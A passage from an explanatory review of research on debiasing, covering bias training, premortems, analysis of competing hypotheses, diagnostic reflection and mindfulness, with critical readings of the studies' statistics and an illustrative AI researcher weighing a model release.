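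In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article for general readers, two members of the team describe how results differed by bias and by teaching method. Confirmation bias was almost impossible to reduce. Students understood it but kept looking for evidence that suited them. Training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence. Educational games worked better than lectures, and courses that covered several biases worked better than courses on one. Michael Noetel, a psychologist on the team, similarly says in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias.

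These comparisons between methods are less reliable than the average. Each trial randomly assigned students to training or a control condition, but researchers chose whether the training was a game or a lecture. Those who build a game may also have more money, keener students or tests that fit their material more closely. The first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues is better evidence for comparing methods because it randomly assigned people to the game or the video and gave both groups the same tests, although the game took longer.

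The average of 0.26 is far below the 1.68 that Morewedge and colleagues reported for their game, but much of the difference comes from how the two figures were calculated. The 1.68 compares scores before and after the game, so it includes the benefit of repeating the test, which the 0.26 excludes because it comes from comparisons with control groups. Averaging three tests also raised the 1.68. Morewedge and colleagues appear to have divided people's gains by the spread of those gains, at least for the taught and untaught kinds of problem, where their published statistics fit that method. This makes d larger than the usual method does if scores before and after correlate at more than 0.5.

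Calculation does not explain all of it, though. Players and viewers took the same tests the same number of times, so comparing the two groups should cancel out the effect of practice. The published statistics imply that players finished the first experiment's session about 1.1 standard deviations less biased than viewers, and were still about 0.5 less biased eight weeks later. In the second experiment the gaps were about 0.5 and 0.3, and the later one was not quite statistically significant. The standard deviation used is the spread that remains after allowing for first-test scores, which makes the gaps somewhat larger than an ordinary d. Although these are advantages over another form of training, most are larger than the average advantage that Swaryandini and colleagues found over control conditions.

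The game may be better than most courses because it gives people practice and personal feedback, while many of the 54 trials probably tested something closer to a lecture. But its makers also had unusual control over the test. Four of the six people who wrote up the experiments had helped to make the first game, and the same team developed the bias tests. Independent analysts checked the data and confirmed the results, which rules out arithmetic errors but doesn't show that another team's test would have given the same result.

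The disagreement about particular biases is harder to resolve. Swaryandini and colleagues describe representativeness as seemingly difficult to overcome, yet it improved more than any other single bias in Pittsburgh. Confirmation bias hardly changed in the trials they reviewed, but it fell markedly among people who played the game. These labels cover very different problems. A player who has learned to change one thing at a time will do well on questions about cakes but may still read only the newspapers he agrees with. The more relevant skill for AI researchers is probably looking as hard for faults in results they like as in results they dislike, and an average over all kinds of confirmation bias is weak evidence of whether training improves that skill.

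### A semester of critical thinking

A single session may be too short to change how people reason. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway followed American undergraduates through a semester of teaching built around five rules. Students learned not to infer a cause from a correlation alone, and to remember that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). They also learned to ignore costs they could not recover, to compare an option with its alternatives (opportunity cost), and to avoid the gambler's fallacy of expecting chance events to even out.

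Students first met an easy case and committed themselves to the rule it illustrated. In the case for opportunity cost, someone who may choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Nearly everyone sees the mistake. A rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses," then helped students remember each rule. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed in harder cases where students were less likely to think of the rule. When they missed it, he could ask whether the case was like the three envelopes. The method resembles training by analogy, but adds months of practice.

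Bishop and colleagues measured the effect by giving students short arguments and asking how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one argument, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over the next two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. A low score is right because crime might have fallen anyway.

The 113 trained students improved substantially on four of the five rules. Their average score on sunk costs, where lower is better, fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while that of 284 students in other philosophy courses stayed at about 5.5. The effect sizes at the end of the semester were 0.91 for causation, 1.35 for opportunity cost, 1.42 for regression to the mean and 2.01 for sunk costs. The training had no reliable effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because the question was too easy. Students already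 scored close to 2 on it before the course began.

Sixteen months after the semester ended, 28 trained and 66 untrained students answered new questions about the same rules. The table shows these 94 students' scores on all three tests. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the difference between the groups at 16 months, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

| Rule | Trained: start, end of semester, 16 months | Untrained: start, end of semester, 16 months | Gap at 16 months (d) |
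|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 4.54, 2.32, 3.39 | 4.32, 4.26, 4.98 | 0.97 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.75, 2.04, 3.18 | 4.75, 4.86, 4.25 | 0.64 |
| Sunk costs | 4.79, 1.54, 1.86 | 5.59, 5.38, 4.17 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity cost | 5.50, 2.39, 2.32 | 5.29, 5.45, 4.95 | 1.52 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 1.96, 1.93, 1.86 | 2.18, 2.35, 2.52 | 0.36 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects above 0.80 that lasted 16 months, but their figures for these students combine all three tests, including the one at the end of the semester, when the gap was large. At 16 months alone, the gap for regression to the mean was 0.64. The gap for sunk costs is overstated because the trained students in this group were already less biased at the start, and adjusting for that reduces it to about 0.9. Both gaps are still large after 16 months, but they come from a quarter of the original students, and those who replied to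 an email about an old course may be the ones who liked it.

The study was not randomised. Students chose their own courses, and those who chose critical thinking may have been readier to learn it. Bishop and colleagues doubt that this explains much, and they are probably right about the immediate results. The two groups started with similar scores, and keenness alone seems unlikely to have moved one group by four points on a seven-point scale while the other stayed where it was. Students' choice of course matters more for judging how well the method would work elsewhere, for example with staff whose employer requires them to take the course. One of the three researchers also taught both critical thinking classes, so the results could be partly due to unusually good teaching.

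Bishop and colleagues addressed the old worry that training only teaches people how to shift their answers. A student could get four of the rules right by distrusting every argument, so the tests included two arguments that broke none of the rules and deserved at least moderate acceptance. Over the semester, trained students' scores on these two fell only slightly, from 4.21 to 3.97 and from 6.10 to 5.88, and the change did not differ reliably from that in the other courses. The trained students had learned to tell bad arguments from acceptable ones, at least among arguments of this type.

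However, recognising the type of question may have been much of the task. All the tests had one question for each rule, laid out as a statement of facts followed by a conclusion. The trained students had spent months on graded exercises about those rules. The 16-month test came from the same researchers, including their former teacher, so many students would have thought of the course before they read the first question.

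## Structured reflection before a decision

Courses on bias aim to improve later judgements, whereas structured reflection takes place while a decision is still open. The best-known techniques come from social psychology, project management, intelligence analysis and medicine. In each technique, people look for reasons their first answer might be wrong.

### Considering the opposite

In the simplest technique, before accepting a conclusion, people ask what they would have made of the evidence if it had pointed the other way, or list reasons why the opposite might be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suggested in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people never think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

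Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other examined how they test their impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both approaches reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense because people who already think they are being fair don't know what to change, and considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

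The technique also works against anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts in a real-world setting a number and asked some of them to list arguments against it, which reduced its effect on their estimates. Nagtegaal and colleagues similarly corrected anchoring in employee performance ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) includes their study among the 100 it reviews. The AI researcher who wrote "about 2%" with her early result of 1% in mind could list reasons why that result might have been too low. For example, the early runs may have contained few requests like those in the fifth set.

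### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists possible reasons. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the version that the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planners of air campaigns, and a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that it wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

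Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins checked the 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington behind this claim and found that people had come up with about 30% more reasons, but that nobody had assessed whether the reasons were any good.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, with other ways of evaluating a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students in five conditions assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

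Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, and the study didn't establish that. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes how just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. A premortem might therefore lower a team's confidence in a sound plan as easily as in a poor one.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did assess the quality of teams' work. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they suggested better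 changes to the plan. They were also more likely to find the serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This is the best evidence for the premortem, although the study had only about 20 teams.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less favourable results from a larger set of studies, comprising three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people. Most participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, while the others set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but they led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

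These participants worked alone, and someone predicting a basketball match is right to see the result as outside their control. A team reviewing its own plan can change more, and it has a manager whose job is to make those changes. Even so, the lack of any effect on action is worrying. If an AI team's premortem produced only causes outside the team's control, such as determined attackers and unlucky timing, the team would be less confident in the release but have nothing to fix.

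### Weighing competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a longer procedure that Richards Heuer developed to help intelligence analysts counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, because it cannot help her choose. She then picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. She also checks whether her conclusion depends on a shaky assumption and notes what future observations would change her mind.

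The AI researcher could apply this to the fifth set of requests, where the model helped with 12% instead of 2%. Suppose she has run two more checks since then.

| Evidence | The fifth set is badly worded | The scoring software miscounts refusals in the fifth set | The safeguards have a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helped with 2% of requests in each of the other four sets | Fits | Fits | Fits |
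| Within the fifth set, it helped with well-worded requests as often as with badly worded ones | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Two colleagues read 30 transcripts and agreed with the software's scores | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

She should choose the gap in the safeguards, because it is the only explanation with no evidence against it. The four good results probably reassured her most, but they don't help her choose between the three explanations because she would expect them under all three.

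The procedure doesn't account for how likely each explanation was to begin with. If nine in ten strange results at her company had turned out to be scoring errors, 30 transcripts might not be enough to rule out another scoring error. The procedure also has no clear rule for when evidence "fits", so two careful analysts could fill in the same table differently.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the procedure on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who averaged 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half to learn it in a half-day session. All 50 analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up.

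Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the right answer:

probability after the evidence ∝ share of the population × how well the evidence fits

The last column below works backwards from this formula, dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Relative fit of the evidence |
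|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The evidence fits the Acanda and the Conda about equally well. Conda is the better answer because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda. Anyone who ignored the population shares would have had trouble choosing between the two.

Of the trained analysts, 36% chose Conda, compared with 33% of the untrained ones. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The training changed how people worked. Among trained analysts, 80% considered which evidence could distinguish the tribes, compared with 32% of the others, and 60% checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with 4%. But only 12% used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel,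 Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that the probabilities the trained analysts gave were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate.

Some of this is due to the task. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure departs from Bayes' theorem when some explanations are much more likely than others from the start, as was true of the case they chose. The untrained analysts also had instructions to consider all the hypotheses, say which evidence was most useful and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, so the trial compared a long form of structured reflection with a short one. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points in favour of the short form to 29 points in favour of the long one.

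Dhami and colleagues doubt that the procedure would do better on real intelligence problems, where the evidence is less tidy. They may be right, but real problems don't always include reliable population shares that analysts could wrongly ignore. Still, the trial undermines the confidence with which intelligence agencies have recommended the procedure. In a separate study, Whitesmith (2019) also found that it failed to reduce confirmation bias.

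### Second thoughts about a diagnosis

Doctors have a similar problem when one disease comes to mind quickly but several others would cause most of the same symptoms. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure for such cases. The doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. She does the same for other possible diagnoses before choosing one. Listing the missing findings is useful because it's easy to overlook the absence of an expected symptom.

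Two reviews rated deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways of improving diagnosis. Lambe, who led one of them, later tested guided reflection with 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). Some students diagnosed fictional cases from first impressions, and others followed a short or long version of guided reflection. Reflection made no difference to accuracy.

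In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who used the procedure on skin conditions became more accurate. Their confidence hardly changed, however, so they were no better at judging how far to trust their answers. In the premortem studies, confidence clearly fell, but there was much less evidence that judgement improved. A release decision depends on both judgement and confidence, because a researcher who correctly concludes that the safeguards probably have a gap still has to judge how sure she is before she asks for a month's delay.

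The medical studies are inconclusive overall. A systematic review based on searches in April 2022 found 17 studies of ways to reduce bias in diagnosis. They tested tools for use during diagnosis, lessons about bias and lessons about how to counter it, and all three approaches had mixed results. None examined decisions in a clinical setting or followed participants over the long term.

Some evidence comes from hospital work outside diagnosis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review cases in which patients had to be readmitted. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and fewer patients returned within 30 days. Few studies of reflection measure an outcome that matters to patients, as this one did. But readmissions depend on much besides the doctor's reasoning, such as the care available at home, so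 the fall doesn't by itself show that reflection was responsible.

### Whether reflection needs knowledge

Differences in expertise might explain the mixed results. People who look again at a case can only find what they know how to look for, so reflection may help experts and do little for beginners. The same review describes a study in which Sílvia Mamede and colleagues asked doctors and students to deliberate over difficult cases. Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, became more accurate on complex cases, but medical students became less accurate. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* reports that Richard Larrick, who has reviewed debiasing research, similarly thinks asking people to justify their decisions can only work if they already know the right strategy.

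Residents differ from students in many ways besides knowledge, though. They have more practice making decisions and may be more willing to change their minds. The residents might also have benefited simply from spending longer on each case.

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) avoided these problems by changing what doctors knew. They chose this approach because they believed that attempts to improve doctors' reasoning had largely failed to reduce errors. Ninety-one residents in Brazil were randomly assigned to study either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. They spent two hours on deliberate reflection about written cases and then compared their answers with experts' answers.

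A week later, Mamede and colleagues tried to induce availability bias, which is judging something likely because it comes easily to mind. Each doctor saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, in what they thought was a separate study. They then diagnosed six new cases of other diseases, three resembling the bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis. The table gives average accuracy from 0 to 1, by whether doctors had studied that group of diseases and whether they had just seen the misleading case.

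| | No misleading case | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Had studied the other diseases | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The misleading case barely reduced the accuracy of doctors who had studied the relevant diseases. Studying the diseases made little difference to accuracy when doctors hadn't seen the misleading case first, so the knowledge seems to have mainly protected them against the bias.

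All the doctors had practised the same reflection procedure, but those who had practised it on jaundice still had poor accuracy on diarrhoea. This suggests that practice in reflecting isn't enough to resist the bias, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach reflection as a general skill. The practice may still have helped, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

It also doesn't settle whether reflection helps only doctors who know about the diseases, because nobody told the doctors to reflect during the final test. In a better test, researchers would teach half the doctors about the diseases and tell half of each group to reflect. If the explanation is right, reflection should help only the doctors who were taught.

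Two results don't fit the explanation well. The students who reflected on skin conditions did improve. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in a small study that Dhami and colleagues describe, found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only in people with no experience of analysis. This was partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. The students may have known enough about skin conditions for reflection to help, but unless researchers measure knowledge beforehand, they can explain any result this way.

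Knowledge probably matters more for some mistakes than for others. Reflection can stop people from overlooking a fact they already have, such as the results of the other four sets, but it cannot supply a fact they never learned. An AI researcher who doesn't know that scoring software can mistake a polite refusal for help will leave that possibility out of her table, however carefully she fills in the rest. The doctors could also learn from tables that experts had completed, but with a new kind of model, there may be no one who can complete one reliably.

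### Trained habits and required steps

At work, no experimenter prompts people to reflect, and they are least likely to do it when they feel sure of their answer. An organisation can make reflection a required step, so that it doesn't depend on people noticing they might be biased. For example, an AI company could refuse to approve a release until the team has held a premortem and recorded what it changed as a result.

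CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement* summarises 38 studies, mostly about biases concerning characteristics such as race. Training often made people more aware of bias but didn't consistently make their decisions fairer, which suggests that raising awareness isn't enough. Prejudice differs from confirmation bias or anchoring, so these findings apply only loosely here.

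Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 studies for evidence on whether it is better to change people or the decisions they face. They distinguish debiasing, which gives people awareness or skills, from choice architecture, which changes how a choice is set up, typically by making the better option the default, so that people tend to choose better without extra effort. Of the 100 studies, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. None directly compared the two. Only five of the debiasing studies took place in the field, compared with 22 of those on choice architecture, and only two of the 100 looked at group decisions.

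Without direct comparisons, Fasolo and colleagues offer only hypotheses about when each approach works better. They expect debiasing to suit complex and uncertain decisions, where nobody knows the best option in advance. They expect choice architecture to suit cases where the best option is clear, people are short of time, or staff change often, since employees who leave take their training with them. By this reasoning, a fast-growing AI company would have grounds to use both, because its release decisions are uncertain and its researchers may be busy and may not stay long.

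A required premortem changes how the organisation makes the decision, but people still have to do the thinking, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. It most resembles the combined approach, and the evidence for that is limited and mixed. In one of the six studies, King and colleagues gave doctors a checklist, warnings and defaults together to reduce prescribing errors. In another, adding training to a change in how people made their choice did not have the desired effect.

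A company could also use pure choice architecture in a release decision by making further testing the default, so that anyone who wants to release the model has to argue for it. But choosing that default means judging that caution is usually the better option, and a bias in that judgement would affect every later decision.

*Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 articles on reducing bias by changing the setting, meaning how information reaches people, how a task is organised or who is in a group. Of the 100 strategies in these articles, 80 were effective, 14 were ineffective and six were partly effective. The review left out training, so it cannot show that changing the setting works better than training.

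An organisation that adopted one of these strategies shouldn't expect it to work four times out of five, despite the 80% figure. That figure is based on what each study's researchers reported, and a strategy counted as effective if it reduced bias by a statistically significant amount, however small. Dharanikota and colleagues warn that successful studies are more likely to get published. All but two of the studies took place in laboratories or other controlled settings, and only 13 recruited people who make such decisions in real life.

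A required step can also become a formality. The trial by Dhami and colleagues shows how this might happen even with willing participants. All 25 trained analysts drew the table as instructed, but only five chose their answer by the central rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could check reached conclusions that matched their reasoning.

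Dhami and colleagues think the analysts had good reason to depart from the procedure and use the evidence in favour as well, since ignoring it loses information. But a manager who saw the 25 completed tables would have assumed that everyone had followed the procedure. In an earlier study by Trent and colleagues, army intelligence officers resisted using the procedure more openly, despite training and repeated instructions.

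An AI company that required premortems would therefore do better to record how often they led to a further test or a change of plan, since it would learn little from counting completed forms. If a hundred premortems in a row changed nothing, the plans might all have been sound, but more likely the teams had already made up their minds.

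## Mindfulness practice and judgement

Mindfulness exercises could improve judgement only indirectly, unlike considering the opposite. Psychologists have two main ideas about how. One is that people who attend to the present think less about what they have already invested, and feel less of the regret that makes a failing project hard to drop. The other is that practice in noticing a thought without acting on it helps people pause between a first impression and a response.

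Mindfulness could reduce sunk-cost bias if the first idea is right, and snap judgements of other people if the second is. For example, the AI researcher might decide that a colleague who keeps objecting to the release is difficult, and then remember that the colleague's manager told him to look for objections.

Neither idea offers an obvious remedy for neglecting base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Maymin and Langer (2021), in *Cognitive biases and mindfulness*, used a typical problem in which a cancer affects 0.1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Respondents had to choose the range containing the probability that someone who tests positive has the cancer. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the cancer and 90 of them test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people, so the probability is 90 out of 5,085, or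 about 1.8%. Only 14 of 109 respondents chose the right range. Even a calm person will get this wrong if she doesn't think to count the false positives, and the same goes for an AI researcher whose monitoring software flags a rare kind of misbehaviour.

### Sunk costs

The main evidence on sunk costs comes from *Debiasing the Mind through Meditation* (Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade, 2014), which reports one correlational study and three experiments. In the correlational study, more mindful people were better at resisting the sunk-cost bias. *Meditation in the Workplace*, a later paper on mindfulness and bias, describes an experiment in which university students either meditated or let their minds wander for 15 minutes. Of those who meditated, 78% resisted the bias, a larger share than in the mind-wandering group.

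In the last experiment, meditation left people less focused on the past and future and in a less negative mood, and these changes statistically accounted for its benefit. That fits the first idea. In safety decisions, a researcher who thinks less about the past and future may be less swayed by sunk costs and drop a doomed project more easily, but may also worry less about the harm a model could do after release.

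The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, raised two other doubts. Letting the mind wander may have made people more prone to the bias, so meditation may not have reduced it. People were also tested straight after meditating, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A good test would also include some projects that deserve more money, to detect whether people have just become more willing to give up on any project.

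### Judging other people

In *Mindfulness Reduces the Correspondence Bias*, Hopthrow, Hooper and colleagues (2017) tested mindfulness on undergraduates at the University of Kent. The correspondence bias, a close relative of the fundamental attribution error, is the tendency to infer character or attitudes from behaviour that the situation explains. Each student read a paragraph for or against nuclear power, knowing that a coin toss had decided which side the writer took, and rated the writer's actual attitude from 1 (very opposed) to 7 (very favourable). Because the side was decided by chance, writers on both sides should get roughly the same average rating, so the gap between the two averages measures the bias.

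Before reading, some students followed a five-minute recording that guided them through eating two raisins slowly, noticing their folds, smell and feel on the tongue. The comparison group varied between experiments. The last column gives the unadjusted p-value for the effect of the exercise, and values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| Students analysed | Comparison group | Gap after mindful eating | Gap in comparison group | p-value |
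|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Ate two raisins without guidance | 3.60 | 4.62 | 0.06 |
| 108 | No exercise | 3.11 | 4.36 | below 0.05 |
| 168 | Ate two raisins without guidance | 3.70 | 4.15 | 0.12 (all three groups) |
| (same experiment) | Counted arrows on a screen, with raisins | 3.70 | 4.78 | (same test) |

The gap was 11% to 29% smaller among students who ate the raisins mindfully than among those who ate them in their own way or did nothing, but most of the bias remained.

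Hopthrow and colleagues reported a significant effect in all three experiments, but only after adjusting for each student's own view of nuclear power. They made this adjustment because people tend to assume that others agree with them. However, students gave their own views after the exercise and the essay, either of which could have influenced those views, so the adjustment may have distorted the comparison. Without the adjustment, only the second experiment has a significant result.

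The third experiment included an arrow-counting group to test whether any task that demands sustained attention would work as well as mindfulness. That group was the most biased, and much of the experiment's result depends on it. Among students who read the essay in favour of nuclear power, mindful eaters gave the writer an average of 5.64 and ordinary eaters 5.71, which is hardly a difference. Five minutes of counting arrows may simply have tired people. The researchers also excluded 14 students for counting badly, but applied no such filter to the other two groups.

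Even if the exercise did reduce the gap, it may not have improved students' judgement. Students might have given ratings near the middle of the scale because they remembered the coin toss, or because they had taken in less of the essay. Hopthrow and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown why the exercise had an effect.

### Noticing new things

Maymin and Langer made a much bolder claim, that people can reduce many biases at once without meditation or any teaching about statistics. They used Langer's definition of mindfulness, noticing new things, which anyone can start doing immediately. Meditation teachers generally assume that mindfulness in their sense takes practice.

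Maymin and Langer surveyed 109 people who found the survey through social media and similar postings. Thirty-two of them, chosen at random, did four short tasks. They compared two computer-generated patterns, looked for a missing fruit in a picture, found both the vase and the faces in an optical illusion, and listed three things around them that they had never noticed before. Another 39 did an easier version, and 38 did no tasks. Everyone then answered questions on 22 biases. The 32 who did the full tasks did better than the other 77 on 19 of the 22. The chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 19 times in 22 tosses is less than one in 2,000, so Maymin and Langer concluded that the tasks worked and were worth about ten points on a 100-point scale.

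Coin tosses are a poor comparison because they are independent, whereas the same 32 people answered every question. If chance put a few more careful reasoners in that group, the group would lead on most questions even if the tasks had no effect. The ten-point difference is also doubtful, because the 22 published differences average only about 5.5 points. On the cancer problem, 5 of the 32 (16%) chose the right range, compared with 9 of the other 77 (12%), and one fewer correct answer among the 32 would nearly close that gap.

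Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, reanalysed the original data by comparing total scores. The group given the full tasks scored 57% and the group given none scored 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). They then ran two larger trials with German speakers, registering their plans in advance. Among the 479 people analysed in the first trial, those who listed three new things scored 43% and those who did nothing scored 44%. Among the 299 analysed in the second, those who did all four tasks scored 45% and those who did none scored 47%.

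These trials also have weaknesses. In the first, the researchers told people to answer "intuitively", which may have discouraged second thoughts, and the exercise group had 211 people while the control group had 268. The reliability of the bias questions was only 0.40 in the first trial and 0.48 in the second, which would make a real effect look smaller. Still, the first trial was large enough to rule out a benefit of even one extra correct answer in 11, though the second was inconclusive on that point.

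Other researchers have often cited Maymin and Langer's study as evidence for mindfulness in general, but neither the study nor the failed replications are evidence about meditation.

### Signs of harm

Some experiments suggest that mindfulness meditation can make memory less accurate. In *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation*, Wilson, Mickes and colleagues (2015) expected meditation to produce false memories because it encourages people not to judge their thoughts. They used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", which lead many people to remember a word like "sleep" that was never on the list. People who had focused on their breathing made this mistake more often than people who had let their minds wander. In a third experiment, meditation made people less accurate at telling what they had seen from what they had imagined.

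Someone on a safety team could make the second kind of mistake if they remembered running a check that the team had only discussed. But memorizing word lists is very different from working at an AI company, where people can look up which checks they ran.

The findings on prejudice also conflict. In two experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Vieth found that brief mindfulness exercises increased the effect of stereotypes on people's decisions, compared with doing nothing, while relaxation reduced it. If mindfulness gave people a useful pause between impression and response, stereotypes should have had less influence.

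In 2018, Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs reported that meditation lowered people's motivation to do a task but didn't worsen their performance. Lower motivation may be harmless when someone else has set the task. It matters more when a researcher must decide for herself whether a doubtful result deserves another week of tests, because it could affect whether she runs them.

### The problem of expectation

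Drug trials can give the comparison group a pill that looks like the real one, but meditation has no equivalent placebo. People who have just spent 15 minutes focusing on their breath know they were meditating and have probably heard that it is good for them, so they may try harder on the test. If the test describes a failing project, they may also guess that a mindful person would abandon it. People who spent the 15 minutes letting their minds wander have no reason to expect a benefit. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the meditation, the expectation, or some ill effect of mind wandering.

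Sherman and Grange (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Mindfulness on False-Memory Susceptibility*, also doubted that mind wandering was the best comparison. They designed a preregistered trial of the false-memory effect with 287 people and had a third group do a join-the-dots puzzle. A neutral task like this can help show whether mind wandering does harm, but it doesn't control for expectation, because few people expect a dot puzzle to clear the mind. A relaxation exercise like Vieth's controls for expectation better, since people may find it as believable as meditation. Researchers can also ask participants beforehand how much they expect to benefit, and check whether the groups differ.

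Thiedmann and colleagues avoided much of the problem by not telling participants that there was another group or that the questions measured bias. They could do this because listing three new things doesn't look like a treatment. An AI company that offered its staff a meditation course could hardly hide what it was.

Questionnaires about mindfulness don't solve the problem, because people who have just been told to pay attention are likely to report that they did. In the third raisin experiment, the mindful students gave themselves higher mindfulness ratings than the ordinary raisin eaters did, but not reliably higher than the students who had counted arrows.

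### Short exercises and lasting practice

Mahmood, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2016), in *A Moment of Mindfulness*, found that five minutes of computer-guided practice could raise people's scores on such a questionnaire. Mindfulness courses usually last about eight weeks, and *Brief mindfulness meditation* describes Buddhist traditions in which people practise daily for years or for life. An effect that appears minutes after a recording may be a calm that wears off by the next meeting. Years of daily meditation might also have an effect even if five minutes of practice does not.

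Self-selection is again a problem in studies of long-term meditation. *Reducing Choice-Blindness?*, for example, compares experienced meditators with non-meditators on whether they notice that an experimenter has swapped the picture they chose for another. People who keep up meditation for years may have been unusually observant before they started, so a difference between the groups would not by itself show that meditation caused it.

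Thiedmann and colleagues examined regular practice in an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who meditated more often did slightly worse on the bias questions, but people who described themselves as more mindful did slightly better. In the second trial, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's preference for rational thinking and their scores on a reasoning test. Perhaps people who like to reason carefully tend to call themselves mindful. To learn what the practice itself does, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of meditation or an equally appealing course, then test them weeks later without mentioning either.

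No experiment appears to have tested whether mindfulness reduces bias in engineers or scientists. The studies above mostly involved students and online volunteers. *Calm and smart?* reviews research on meditation and risky decisions, including a survey of 309 college students and a study of 18 people who had stopped using drugs. Engineers and scientists may reason differently from these people, and they also face different decisions. A student who reads about a failing investment has put nothing into it, whereas a researcher with six months of her own work at stake has stronger feelings to let go of. Meditation might therefore help her more, or a few minutes of it might make no difference.

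## Forecasting training scored against real events

In most of the studies so far, researchers wrote test problems to bring out a particular bias, and people who had just taken a course could often guess which lesson applied. Forecasting is a harder test of training. When people estimate the chance that a prime minister will leave office by 1 January, even the researchers don't yet know the answer, and the question contains no hint about which bias to avoid.

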